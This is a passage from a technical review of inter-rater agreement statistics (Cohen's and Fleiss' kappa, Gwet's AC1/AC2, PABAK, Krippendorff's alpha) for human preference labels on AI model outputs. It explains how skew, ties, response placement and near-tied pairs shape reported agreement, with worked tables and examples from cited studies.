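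- *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare AI-produced work, such as presentations and spreadsheets, with work by a human professional. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one chose a tie.

The table gives agreement between experts. Percentages marked "about" are conversions from kappa that assume raters used both options equally often.

| Source | Task | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
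|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Healthcare | 87% | 0.82 (weighted) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Natural science | 82% | 0.76 (weighted) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Engineering | 82% | 0.75 (weighted) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 0.70 (weighted) |
| *BigCodeArena* | Code, after running it | 83% | 0.67 |
| *VisionArena* | Images, ties excluded | 77% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | Law and regulation | about 75% | 0.503 |
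| Lv and colleagues | Science and technology | about 74% | 0.476 |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | Daily life | about 69% | 0.371 |
| Lv and colleagues | Arts | about 67% | 0.348 |

Experts agreed more often about the humanities in SciArena than about science and technology in the research reports. This difference can't be attributed to topic, because the datasets also differ in label format and in how closely matched the compared answers are. SciArena compares dozens of models of very different strength, while Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each prompt to make the comparisons difficult.

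### Standards, quality gaps and skew

Agreement can differ between two categories because of how clear the standard is, how far apart the responses are in quality, or how evenly raters use the labels. Only the clarity of the standard is about the task itself.

Researchers can change the standard raters apply without changing the task. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, three people judged whether each response was correct. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of unanimous judgments rose from 61% to 75%, equivalent to a rise in agreement between pairs of raters from 74% to about 83%.

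A clear standard can still be hard to apply. Mathematics and code have right answers, but *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts them, along with long factual answers, among the hardest responses to compare. A rater can easily miss one false statement among many and choose the better-written response. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, people working without AI help matched the reference labels less often than AI models working under human guidance, and the gap was widest on objective tasks. The high agreement in BigCodeArena may come as much from running the programs as from the subject matter.

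Creative work doesn't always produce low agreement either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects earlier figures on how well people agree when rating writing. Alpha was 0.12 for crowdworkers rating how funny 10,000 texts were, but 0.40 for seven joke writers rating 80 texts. Readers rating how suspenseful a story was reached 0.52 to 0.57, while experts rating the quality of an argument reached at most 0.22.

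Whether low agreement is a problem also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should reduce disagreement about features anyone can observe, because it is noise, but keep disagreement that comes from personal experience and beliefs, because it is information. On that view, a kappa of 0.35 for code would be a reason to improve the instructions, while the same value for poetry might accurately reflect how much readers differ.

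The quality gap between two models can affect agreement as much as the topic does. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where users vote between two anonymous models. Two experts agreed on 89.8% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but on only 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. This difference of about 10 points is larger than the gap between healthcare and the humanities in SciArena. GDPval's graders also agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If a dataset pairs strong models with weak ones more often on coding prompts than on poetry prompts, its agreement rates will make coding look more objective than it is.

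Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if most labels are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of published papers. Two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that about 89% of the labels were "correct", so the scientists would agree about 80% of the time by chance. A category with a smaller share of correct criticisms could have lower raw agreement but a higher kappa.

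### What a pooled figure hides

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are about code, with 85% raw agreement, and half are creative writing, with 60%. The pooled agreement is 72.5%, close to the 73% that raters reached for WebGPT and InstructGPT. The pooled kappa is 0.45, but kappa is 0.70 for code and only 0.20 for creative writing. A developer who saw only the pooled figure might pay for a third rater on every pair, when the money would be better spent on the creative half.

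The pooled figure also changes with the mix of prompts:

| Share of code pairs | Pooled agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

A developer could therefore double kappa from one release to the next by collecting more coding prompts, even if the same raters judged each kind of prompt exactly as before.

When raters give scores or yes-or-no labels, pooling categories can produce a higher kappa than any single category has. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 90% of questions about one quality and 10% of questions about another, and their answers are otherwise unrelated. They agree 82% of the time on each quality, but that is the agreement expected by chance, so both kappas are 0. If the two qualities are pooled in equal numbers, half of each rater's answers are "yes". The raters still agree 82% of the time, but chance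 agreement drops to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.64.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar effect on a smaller scale. Its pooled Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, which the study notes is higher than the average across its separate dimensions, because differences between dimensions count toward the pooled figure. Comparison labels coded as left or right mostly avoid the problem if researchers shuffle the responses, since each side is then preferred about equally often in every category.

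## Does correcting for chance help or mislead?

Correcting for chance can expose raters who agree out of habit, but it can also make good agreement look poor when most labels are the same. In a typical case, the scientists agreed on 85.8% of criticisms but had a kappa of only 0.28. With comparison labels, the corrected score also depends on whether the analyst records each choice by position (left or right) or by the model that wrote the chosen response.

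### Two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990) described two ways kappa can contradict common sense. Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) illustrates both with sets of 100 yes-or-no judgments. The examples below adapt these, treating "yes" as a preference for a new model's response and "no" as a preference for an old model's.

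The first paradox is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one label dominates:

| | Balanced labels | One label dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose new | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater 1 chooses new | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 chooses new | 6 | 5 |
| Both choose old | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The second is that kappa can be higher when the two raters use the labels at different rates:

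| | Similar rates | Different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose new | 45 | 25 |
| Only rater 1 chooses new | 15 | 35 |
| Only rater 2 chooses new | 25 | 5 |
| Both choose old | 15 | 35 |
| Share choosing new (rater 1, rater 2) | 60%, 70% | 60%, 30% |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The raters in the right-hand column disagree about which model is better overall, yet their kappa is twice as high. Because their rates differ by 30 points, they can agree on at most 70% of pairs, and they would agree on only 46% by chance. Agreeing on 60% is therefore a better result for them than for raters with similar rates, but it is debatable whether it deserves a higher score.

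AI judges provide an extreme example of the first paradox. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess 300 AI responses, many giving advice in regulated fields, then assess the same responses in five other languages. When judging whether a response was a refusal, Command-A gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. Gemini's verdicts matched 99.88% of the time, and its alpha was 0.86.

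One stray label is enough to produce Command-A's figures. Six languages form 15 pairs per response, or 4,500 in all. A single "refusal" among 1,800 labels creates disagreement in 5 of those pairs, leaving 99.89% agreement. Two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ just as rarely, so alpha is exactly 0. If the judge had also called one other response a refusal in all six languages, agreement would still be 99.89%, but alpha would be 0.86. Vishnubhotla and colleagues interpret high overlap with low alpha as a sign that agreement reflects the dominant label rather than reliable judgment. But there were almost no refusals to test the judge on here, so an alpha of zero is weak evidence that it was unreliable.

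### The same choices, coded two ways

Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one on 100 pairs. They agree on 80 pairs, and each prefers the new model in 85. Only one table fits these figures:

| Coded by model | Rater 2: new | Rater 2: old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: new | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Rater 1: old | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so

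$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = 0.22$$

Gwet's AC1 has a different chance term. With two options it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of either label. Here that is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.80 - 0.255}{1 - 0.255} = 0.73$$

Now suppose the interface placed the new model on the left at random, and the analyst records which side each rater chose. On average, half of the 75 pairs where both chose the new model become "both left" and half become "both right". The 5 pairs where both chose the old model divide in the same way, as do the disagreements:

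| Coded by side | Rater 2: left | Rater 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: left | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: right | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Chance agreement is now 0.50 under both formulas, since 0.5² + 0.5² and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 both equal 0.50. Kappa and AC1 are therefore both (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Recoding renames both raters' labels for each pair in the same way, so they still agree on the same 80 pairs. But chance agreement depends on how often labels from unrelated pairs match. If we take rater 1's label for one pair and rater 2's for another, both will probably be "new model", but the chosen responses will be on the same side only half the time.

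The two kappas therefore have different zero points. When choices are coded by side, a kappa of 0 means that the raters' choices are unrelated. When they are coded by model, it means that both raters may often prefer the new model but do not agree on which pairs are exceptions. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed measuring agreement on each label separately, which can show whether agreement is weaker on the exceptions. When one rater chooses the new model, the other does so 88% of the time (75 of 85). When one chooses the old model, the other agrees only 33% of the time (5 of 15), which is still more than the 15% expected by chance.

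Which coding is more useful depends on the purpose. These raters are good enough for someone who only wants to know which model wins more often, since both prefer the new one 85% of the time. A developer training a reward model should worry about the 33%, because the labels contain little reliable information about when the old model does better. Coding by side better measures whether two people would choose the same response.

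Other codings can isolate other shared tastes. If each rater chose the longer response 70% of the time, coding the same choices as "longer" or "shorter" would give a chance agreement of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.52. This kappa measures the raters' agreement beyond a common preference for length.

### What chance correction can catch

Two raters who never read the responses and each click on the left one 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. That is within the normal range for preference datasets, so raw agreement would not reveal the problem.

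| Coding | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By side | 68% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| By model, random placement | 68% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When choices are coded by side, kappa fully exposes the raters' habit of favoring one side. Coding by model hides the habit, because random placement makes each rater appear to choose the new model half the time. AC1 does worse still here, giving raters who read nothing a score of 0.53 even when choices are coded by side. This is the best practical argument for using the older coefficients and coding by side.

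Even so, kappa only detects habits that don't depend on the content. Suppose both raters agree perfectly on the easy half of the pairs and always click left on the other half because they can't decide. They agree on every pair, so kappa is 1 under either coding, although half the labels reflect only screen position. The only clue is that both raters chose left 75% of the time.

A better safeguard is to shuffle the order of the responses separately for each rater and compare which response they chose. Two people who click without reading will then agree on half the pairs, even if both always click left. For the raters who always click left when undecided, agreement would drop from 100% to 75% and kappa from 1 to 0.50.

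### How a tie label changes the chance level

If a share t of all labels are ties and the rest divide evenly between left and right, the pooled chance of an exact match is

$$A_e = t^2 + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

Chance agreement falls from one half to a minimum of one third as ties become more common, then rises again once ties dominate. AC1 follows the opposite pattern. Its general formula for Q options, where π_k is the average share of option k, is

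$$A_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{Q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

The table below holds raw agreement at 63%, the figure for MT-Bench's first turn with ties included, and varies only the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Pooled chance | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 chance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie option | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Option offered but never used | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
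| 10% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

AC1 changes less than kappa as ties become more common, but adding a tie button that nobody presses nearly doubles it, from 0.26 to 0.51. Scott criticized S for the same flaw, although S would rise only to 0.45. Comparing AC1 between studies therefore requires knowing which options the analyst counted, as well as which ones raters used.

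### Adjusting for prevalence and bias

In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two causes of the paradoxes. Their prevalence index, PI, is the share of pairs where both raters choose one label minus the share where both choose the other. Their bias index, BI, is the difference between the raters' rates of choosing a given label. The chance terms for two options then become easy to compare:

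| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value when coded by model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | (1 + PI²)/2 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | (1 + PI² − BI²)/2 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (1 − PI²)/2 | 0.73 |

The last column refers to the two raters who each prefer the new model 85% of the time, for whom PI is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 and BI is 0. Skew raises kappa's chance term and lowers AC1's by the same amount. When the two raters prefer the new model at different rates, Cohen's chance term falls, which produces the second paradox.

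Byrt and colleagues' remedy, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals $2A_o - 1$. With two options it is the same as S. An appealing argument for using it on comparison labels is that randomizing which side each response appears on also sets chance agreement to one half. PABAK coded by model is 0.60, the same as ordinary kappa coded by side.

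The objection is that PABAK contains no information beyond raw agreement. The two left-clicking raters score 0.36 on PABAK but 0 on kappa. Byrt and colleagues also recommended reporting the bias and prevalence indexes alongside kappa, which addresses this, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several measures. They prefer B, a coefficient Bangdiwala devised. B stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates, but two raters flipping coins would score 0.25, so readers cannot interpret it on kappa's scale.

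### Gwet's case for AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet argues that label frequencies don't show how people guess. If the new model really is better in 85% of pairs, careful raters will choose it about 85% of the time, but that doesn't mean they would guess "new model" 85% of the time when unsure. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, a 2025 paper on a generalized Fleiss' kappa, reports Gwet's related objection that the usual chance term uses all ratings, even though only some involve guessing.

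AC1 instead combines two estimates. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, give the derivation for two options:

$$A_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{1/4} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

AC1's chance term is one half multiplied by a fraction. The one half is the probability that two raters match if they both guess between two options. The fraction estimates how likely a rater is to guess. It is the variance of the labels divided by the largest possible variance, which assumes that harder tasks produce more varied labels. For the raters who each choose the new model 85% of the time, the fraction is 0.51, so the chance term is what we would expect if they guessed about half the time.

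This argument is weakened by the fact that varied labels do not necessarily indicate difficulty. If half the pairs have an obviously better response on the left and half on the right, the task is easy, but the fraction is 1. When responses are placed randomly and labels are coded by side, the fraction is always close to 1, however clear the choices are. AC1 then loses its only information about guessing and becomes $2A_o - 1$.

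Krippendorff also objected that AC1 appears to subtract expected disagreement where it should subtract expected agreement, because its chance term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ. Feng and Zhao reply that this term matches the formula for expected disagreement algebraically but comes from different assumptions. Their reply defends the derivation of the term but does not show that label variance measures guessing.

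Using AC1 instead of kappa can also change which pair of raters appears to agree more. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians had a lower kappa than another for schizoid personality disorder (0.600 versus 0.737) but a higher AC1 (0.840 versus 0.820). The study also applies Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, so another pair's agreement is "moderate" by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review, describes applying the labels to AC1 as inappropriate because the two coefficients cannot be compared.

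AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses. If $w_{kl}$ is the credit for labels k and l, from 0 to 1, its chance term is

$$A_e^{\text{AC2}} = \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}}{Q(Q-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{Q}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

AC2 reduces to AC1 when only exact matches get credit. In the earlier example with two strengths of preference on each side, quadratic weighting gives an AC2 of 0.73, compared with a weighted kappa of 0.66. The gap is modest because the labels are fairly evenly spread. Meta used AC2 to report agreement among raters who compared Llama 2's responses with those of other models.

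### Krippendorff's defense

Krippendorff holds that reliable labels must distinguish one item from another. Alpha is therefore zero when observers cannot tell the items apart, or when they draw labels at random from the population distribution, as estimated by pooling everyone's labels. On this view, the chance term is a baseline for labels that carry no information about individual items, and it does not have to describe how anyone guesses.

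The strongest example for this position is another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables. Two raters both choose the new model in 90 of 100 pairs. Each chooses the old model in five of the remaining pairs, but never in the same pair. Kappa is −0.05, while PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. These labels are no help in finding the pairs where the old model's response was better, so a score near zero seems right.

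Critics answer that the raters still agreed on 90 pairs and may well have been correct about all of them. In the critics' view, calling the data unreliable ignores the common case because the raters did badly on the rare one. Krippendorff responds that data with so little variation contain little information about reliability. Feng and Zhao maintain that the paradox persists even in data that meet his standard for sufficient information.

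Much of this dispute is about what "reliable" means. The labels can be good evidence that the new model usually wins but useless for identifying the exceptions, and no single number can measure both.

### Do raters guess the way the formulas imply?

Some critics reject all existing chance models. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that the standard correction makes sense only if raters deliberately label at random as much as possible. Real raters usually try to answer and guess only when they cannot tell.

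The researchers tested this with a task that had correct answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and their answers were assembled into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments. The researchers designed the bars so that people would guess only between the two longest. Two guessers are equally likely to agree on the right bar and on the wrong one, so doubling the number of wrong agreements gives an estimate of all the agreement due to guessing. The researchers subtracted this estimate from raw agreement to get their measure of true reliability.

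| Share of the more common answer | True reliability | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability between sessions. AC1 explained 72%, while kappa, pi and alpha each explained 31%. From the easiest task to the hardest, real chance agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38, but kappa's estimate of it fell from 0.63 to 0.51. One likely reason is that guessing spreads the answers more evenly across labels, which lowers an estimate based on label frequencies.

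The experiment is good evidence that kappa's chance term does not measure guessing, but weaker evidence that raw agreement is the best coefficient. Raw agreement equals true reliability plus chance agreement by definition, so it had an advantage. In the 99% condition, a session contains only about one unusual item, and kappa depends heavily on whether both raters spot it. Krippendorff would say that such a session contains almost no information about reliability.

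AC1 came closest to true reliability on average, but difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in its chance term. Feng and Zhao had earlier reported a strong positive relationship between the two. AC1 may therefore have performed well for reasons other than those Gwet's theory gives.

In *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) add that fixed thresholds for kappa or alpha favor studies with evenly split labels. They recommend choosing two or more coefficients that suit the situation, and rank 23 coefficients by how high their scores tend to be. They also note that some researchers now report only raw agreement.

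Dropping the chance correction entirely would go too far for preference data. Without an answer key, researchers can't count wrong agreements to estimate guessing, as the bar experiment did. Raw agreement alone also wouldn't reveal the two raters who clicked left without reading. Reporting how often each rater chose left makes raw agreement much more informative.

### Equal kappas, unequal agreement

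*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of coefficient can matter. The study compared systems that reorder search results by relevance. Three annotators from a pool of 46 reviewed each of 311 contests between two systems. They saw the top five documents from both systems, mixed in random order, and answered four questions about each document. The researchers scored both systems from each annotator's answers and counted the higher-scoring system as that annotator's pick. These picks are inferred preferences, since nobody directly compared the two lists.

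| | Pick of the better list | Is the document "Complete"? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 72.1% | about 88% (calculated) |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.421 | 0.411 |
| AC1 | about 0.44–0.46 (calculated) | 0.846 |

"Complete" meant that a document fully resolved the search on its own, and annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time. Pooled chance agreement is therefore 0.118² + 0.882² = 0.792. A kappa of 0.411 implies raw agreement of 0.792 + 0.411 × 0.208, or 87.7%. Working back from AC1 gives 87.8%, so the published figures are consistent.

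The two tasks look equally reliable by kappa, but annotators did far better on "Complete" by AC1. Calculating agreement separately for each answer explains the difference. When one annotator said no, another agreed about 93% of the time, compared with about 48% when one said yes. Someone filtering out incomplete documents could reasonably trust these answers, but someone looking for complete ones would want a second opinion.

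For the overall document grades, which run from 0 to 4, Schmidt and colleagues also report an AC2 of 0.630 and an alpha of 0.571, so the choice of coefficient matters much less here. For their main analyses, they used averages and majority verdicts from at least three annotators, which are more reliable than single grades.

For picks, agreement of 72.1% and a kappa of 0.421 imply chance agreement of 0.518. The study describes chance as one half, which would give a kappa of 0.442. A modest lean toward one side could produce the difference, although the majority verdicts were almost evenly split, with 139 for one list, 150 for the other and 22 undecided. The treatment of ties could also explain it. The share of each label among the picks would settle the question.

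### What readers need to recompute a coefficient

For two raters and two options, readers can calculate every coefficient discussed here from the four cells of the agreement table, or from raw agreement and each rater's label shares, which determine those cells. A preference study should report these numbers twice, with labels coded first by side and then by model. It should also report whether all raters saw the responses in the same order.

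Sometimes a reader can recover missing figures from two coefficients. With two options, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 together determine pooled chance agreement:

$$A_e = \frac{1-\kappa}{2-\kappa-\text{AC1}}$$

For "Complete", this gives 0.793, which implies raw agreement of 87.8%. The method fails if kappa and AC1 are both 1, or if the analyst calculated them on different sets of labels.

More complicated designs require more detail:

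- With three or more raters, readers need the number of people who gave each label to each pair. Averages across the dataset are not enough to recalculate agreement after removing a category or a group of pairs.
- With a tie option, they need the share of ties and the rule for scoring a tie against a winner. They also need to know about any options that nobody used, because these affect S and AC1.
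- With a strength scale, they need the full table of label combinations and the penalty for each kind of disagreement.
- If the team removed raters, labels or pairs, they need the same counts from before the removal.

Releasing the individual labels lets readers compare different codings of the answers, test whether raters favor the response on the left, and calculate confidence intervals that account for several labels on the same pair. Each row should contain an anonymous rater code, the pair, the models that wrote the two responses, which response appeared on the left, and the rater's original answer, including ties.

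## How much agreement is possible when responses are nearly tied?

Two careful raters who judge a near-tie will choose the same response only about half the time. Many near-ties in a dataset therefore limit how often raters can agree, however well researchers train them. A low kappa can mean that the raters did poor work or that the responses were hard to tell apart.

### Where the limit comes from

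Suppose attentive raters prefer response A to response B with probability p. Two of them, judging independently, both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². Their chance of agreeing is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1 + (2p-1)^2}{2}$$

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 or −1 when everyone prefers the same response. If researchers shuffle the responses and code choices by side, chance agreement is one half, so kappa is twice the average agreement minus 1:

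$$\kappa = \text{average of } (2p-1)^2 \text{ over all pairs}$$

Squaring makes moderately close pairs contribute very little to the average. A pair with p = 0.95 contributes 0.81, one with p = 0.75 contributes 0.25, and one with p = 0.60 contributes only 0.04.

If 40% of the pairs in a dataset are clear (p = 0.95) and 60% are close (p = 0.60), raters agree on 90.5% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, for an average of 67%. Kappa is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.35. This is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low to meet the usual standard in content analysis, even though none of the raters were careless.

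The result depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of clear pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.19 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 91% | 0.81 |

Careless rating can lower kappa just as a harder set of pairs can. If every rater answered a random tenth of the pairs by flipping a coin, kappa in the example would fall from 0.35 to 0.28. If the raters stayed attentive but the share of clear pairs dropped from 40% to 30%, kappa would fall to 0.27. Someone who saw only the kappas could not tell whether the raters had been careless or the pairs had been harder.

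The formula also shows that the conventional thresholds are high. If all pairs were equally hard, a kappa of 0.8 would require about 95% of people to prefer the same response in each pair.

Raters can exceed the limit by luck in a small sample. They can also exceed it if they are not independent, for example because they discuss the pairs or both click left whenever they are undecided.

### From score gaps to kappa

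The Bradley-Terry model expresses the same limit in terms of quality scores. If d is the difference between the two responses' scores, then 2p − 1 equals tanh(d/2), so

$$\kappa = \text{average of } \tanh^2(d/2)$$

In the example, the clear pairs have a gap of 2.94 points and the close ones a gap of 0.41. Real gaps vary more smoothly. If they follow a normal distribution centered on zero, agreement depends only on how widely they spread:

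| Standard deviation of the score gap | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.63 |

The 73% agreement between WebGPT's raters would fit a standard deviation of about 2.4.

### Do evenly matched models produce near-ties?

If there are no ties, Model A's win rate is the average of p over all prompts. Because the formula squares 2p − 1, agreement is at least w² + (1 − w)² when the win rate is w. For example, if A wins 90% of the time, raters agree on at least 82% of pairs.

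Raters can agree on most pairs even when two models are evenly matched overall. If A's response is clearly better on half the prompts and B's is clearly better on the other half, each model wins 50% of the time, yet raters agree on 90.5% of pairs. Evenly matched models lower agreement only if their responses to individual prompts are also close in quality, which has to be checked with data.

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's chat models with competitors on more than 4,000 prompts. Three raters judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, with "About the same" in the middle. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. It was near the bottom of that range for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, where Llama won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. It was near the top when one model clearly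 won, as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did against Falcon-40B, with a win rate above 75%. Earlier trials with five raters per pair gave similar agreement, as the formula predicts, because extra raters make the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

Part of Meta's range may come from the coefficient itself. If the analysts coded ratings by model, AC2's chance term would be smaller when one model usually won. With two options, 75% agreement gives an AC1 of 0.50 when each model wins half the time and 0.63 when one wins 80% of the time. That 0.13 difference is most of the 0.18 width of Meta's range, although the figures for a seven-point scale would differ.

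Raw percentages avoid this problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports how often GPT-4 and human raters chose the same winner for each pairing of six models. Agreement rose from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched. These figures leave out ties and compare an AI judge with people, so they are not estimates of agreement between humans. But if evenly matched models produced only near-ties, their agreement rate would have been close to 50% rather than 70%, so many of their answers must have differed enough for one to be recognizably better.

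*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between people. Five experts ranked long reports by six AI research systems answering computer science questions. They saw three reports at a time, could declare ties, and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three. Two experts ranked each set.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
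|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% |

The same experts followed the same instructions throughout, so skill and effort explain little of the rise from 55.3% to 73.1%. The two best systems were also related, since one was a small model trained on the kind of output the other produced. However, if the study sampled systems evenly, each pairing had only about 40 comparisons, and the 18-point difference is about 1.7 times its standard error.

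### What the tie label hides in MT-Bench

Near-ties affect a dataset differently if raters can decline to pick a winner. In the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, two humans agreed on 63% of 721 votes when ties were included and 81% of 479 votes when they were excluded. The second turn was similar, at 67% of 707 votes and 82% of 474.

These counts allow a rough reconstruction of how the first-turn votes compared, if the percentages give every vote equal weight:

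| Two humans' labels | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 54% |
| Both a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One tie, one winner | 176 | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 13% |

About two-thirds of the disagreements were over whether either response had won, and the rest were over which one. The table also implies that about 21% of labels were ties. With the remaining labels split evenly between left and right, chance agreement is 0.36, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43.

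Hard comparisons were probably underrepresented from the start. Raters could skip up to five questions if they were not confident.

GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes without ties, compared with 81% agreement between two humans. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than people did. The study gives the example of three humans who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge who picks A matches two of the three humans. A judge who always picks the more popular response agrees with a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is never less than the probability that two random raters agree, p² + (1 − p)². In the example with 40% clear pairs, such a judge would match a random rater 74% of the time, compared with 67% for two raters.

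In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed 761 MT-Bench examples that had at least two human labels. They report 82.7% accuracy for the humans but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478, with a tie treated as midway between a win for one response and a win for the other. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which accuracy does not correct for.

Chance agreement is only part of the explanation, because accuracy here means matching the majority of human votes, and that majority includes the rater's own vote. When two people label an example and disagree, MT-Bench's rule gives each of them half credit, so 65% agreement between two raters would appear as 82.5% agreement with the majority. MT-Bench's figures for agreement with the majority, with ties included, are 81% on the first turn and 83% on the second.

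| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Rater with majority | 82.7% |
| Rater with rater | about 65% (calculated) |
| Rater with rater, corrected for chance | about 0.45 (calculated) |
| As above, with partial credit for a tie against a winner | 0.478 |

The first step, from 82.7% to 65%, has nothing to do with chance correction. All four figures can describe the same set of votes.

In a recent dataset, Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% overall agreement between experts, counting it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. They write that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could not raise it above 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. The 82.9% is consistent with full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only 17% of comparisons, and half credit would give about 69% agreement.

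### How dataset design moves the limit

Developers can raise or lower the possible agreement by choosing which pairs to collect and which to keep. The table applies several common practices to the example dataset. The shares in the last two rows are illustrative because the real effect depends on the models.

| Change | Share of clear pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% | 0.35 |
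| Remove half of the close pairs | 57% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Offer a tie label, then exclude ties | 60% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Pair a strong model with a weak one | 80% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Sample both responses from one strong model | 20% | 60% | 0.19 |

The raters are equally careful in every row.

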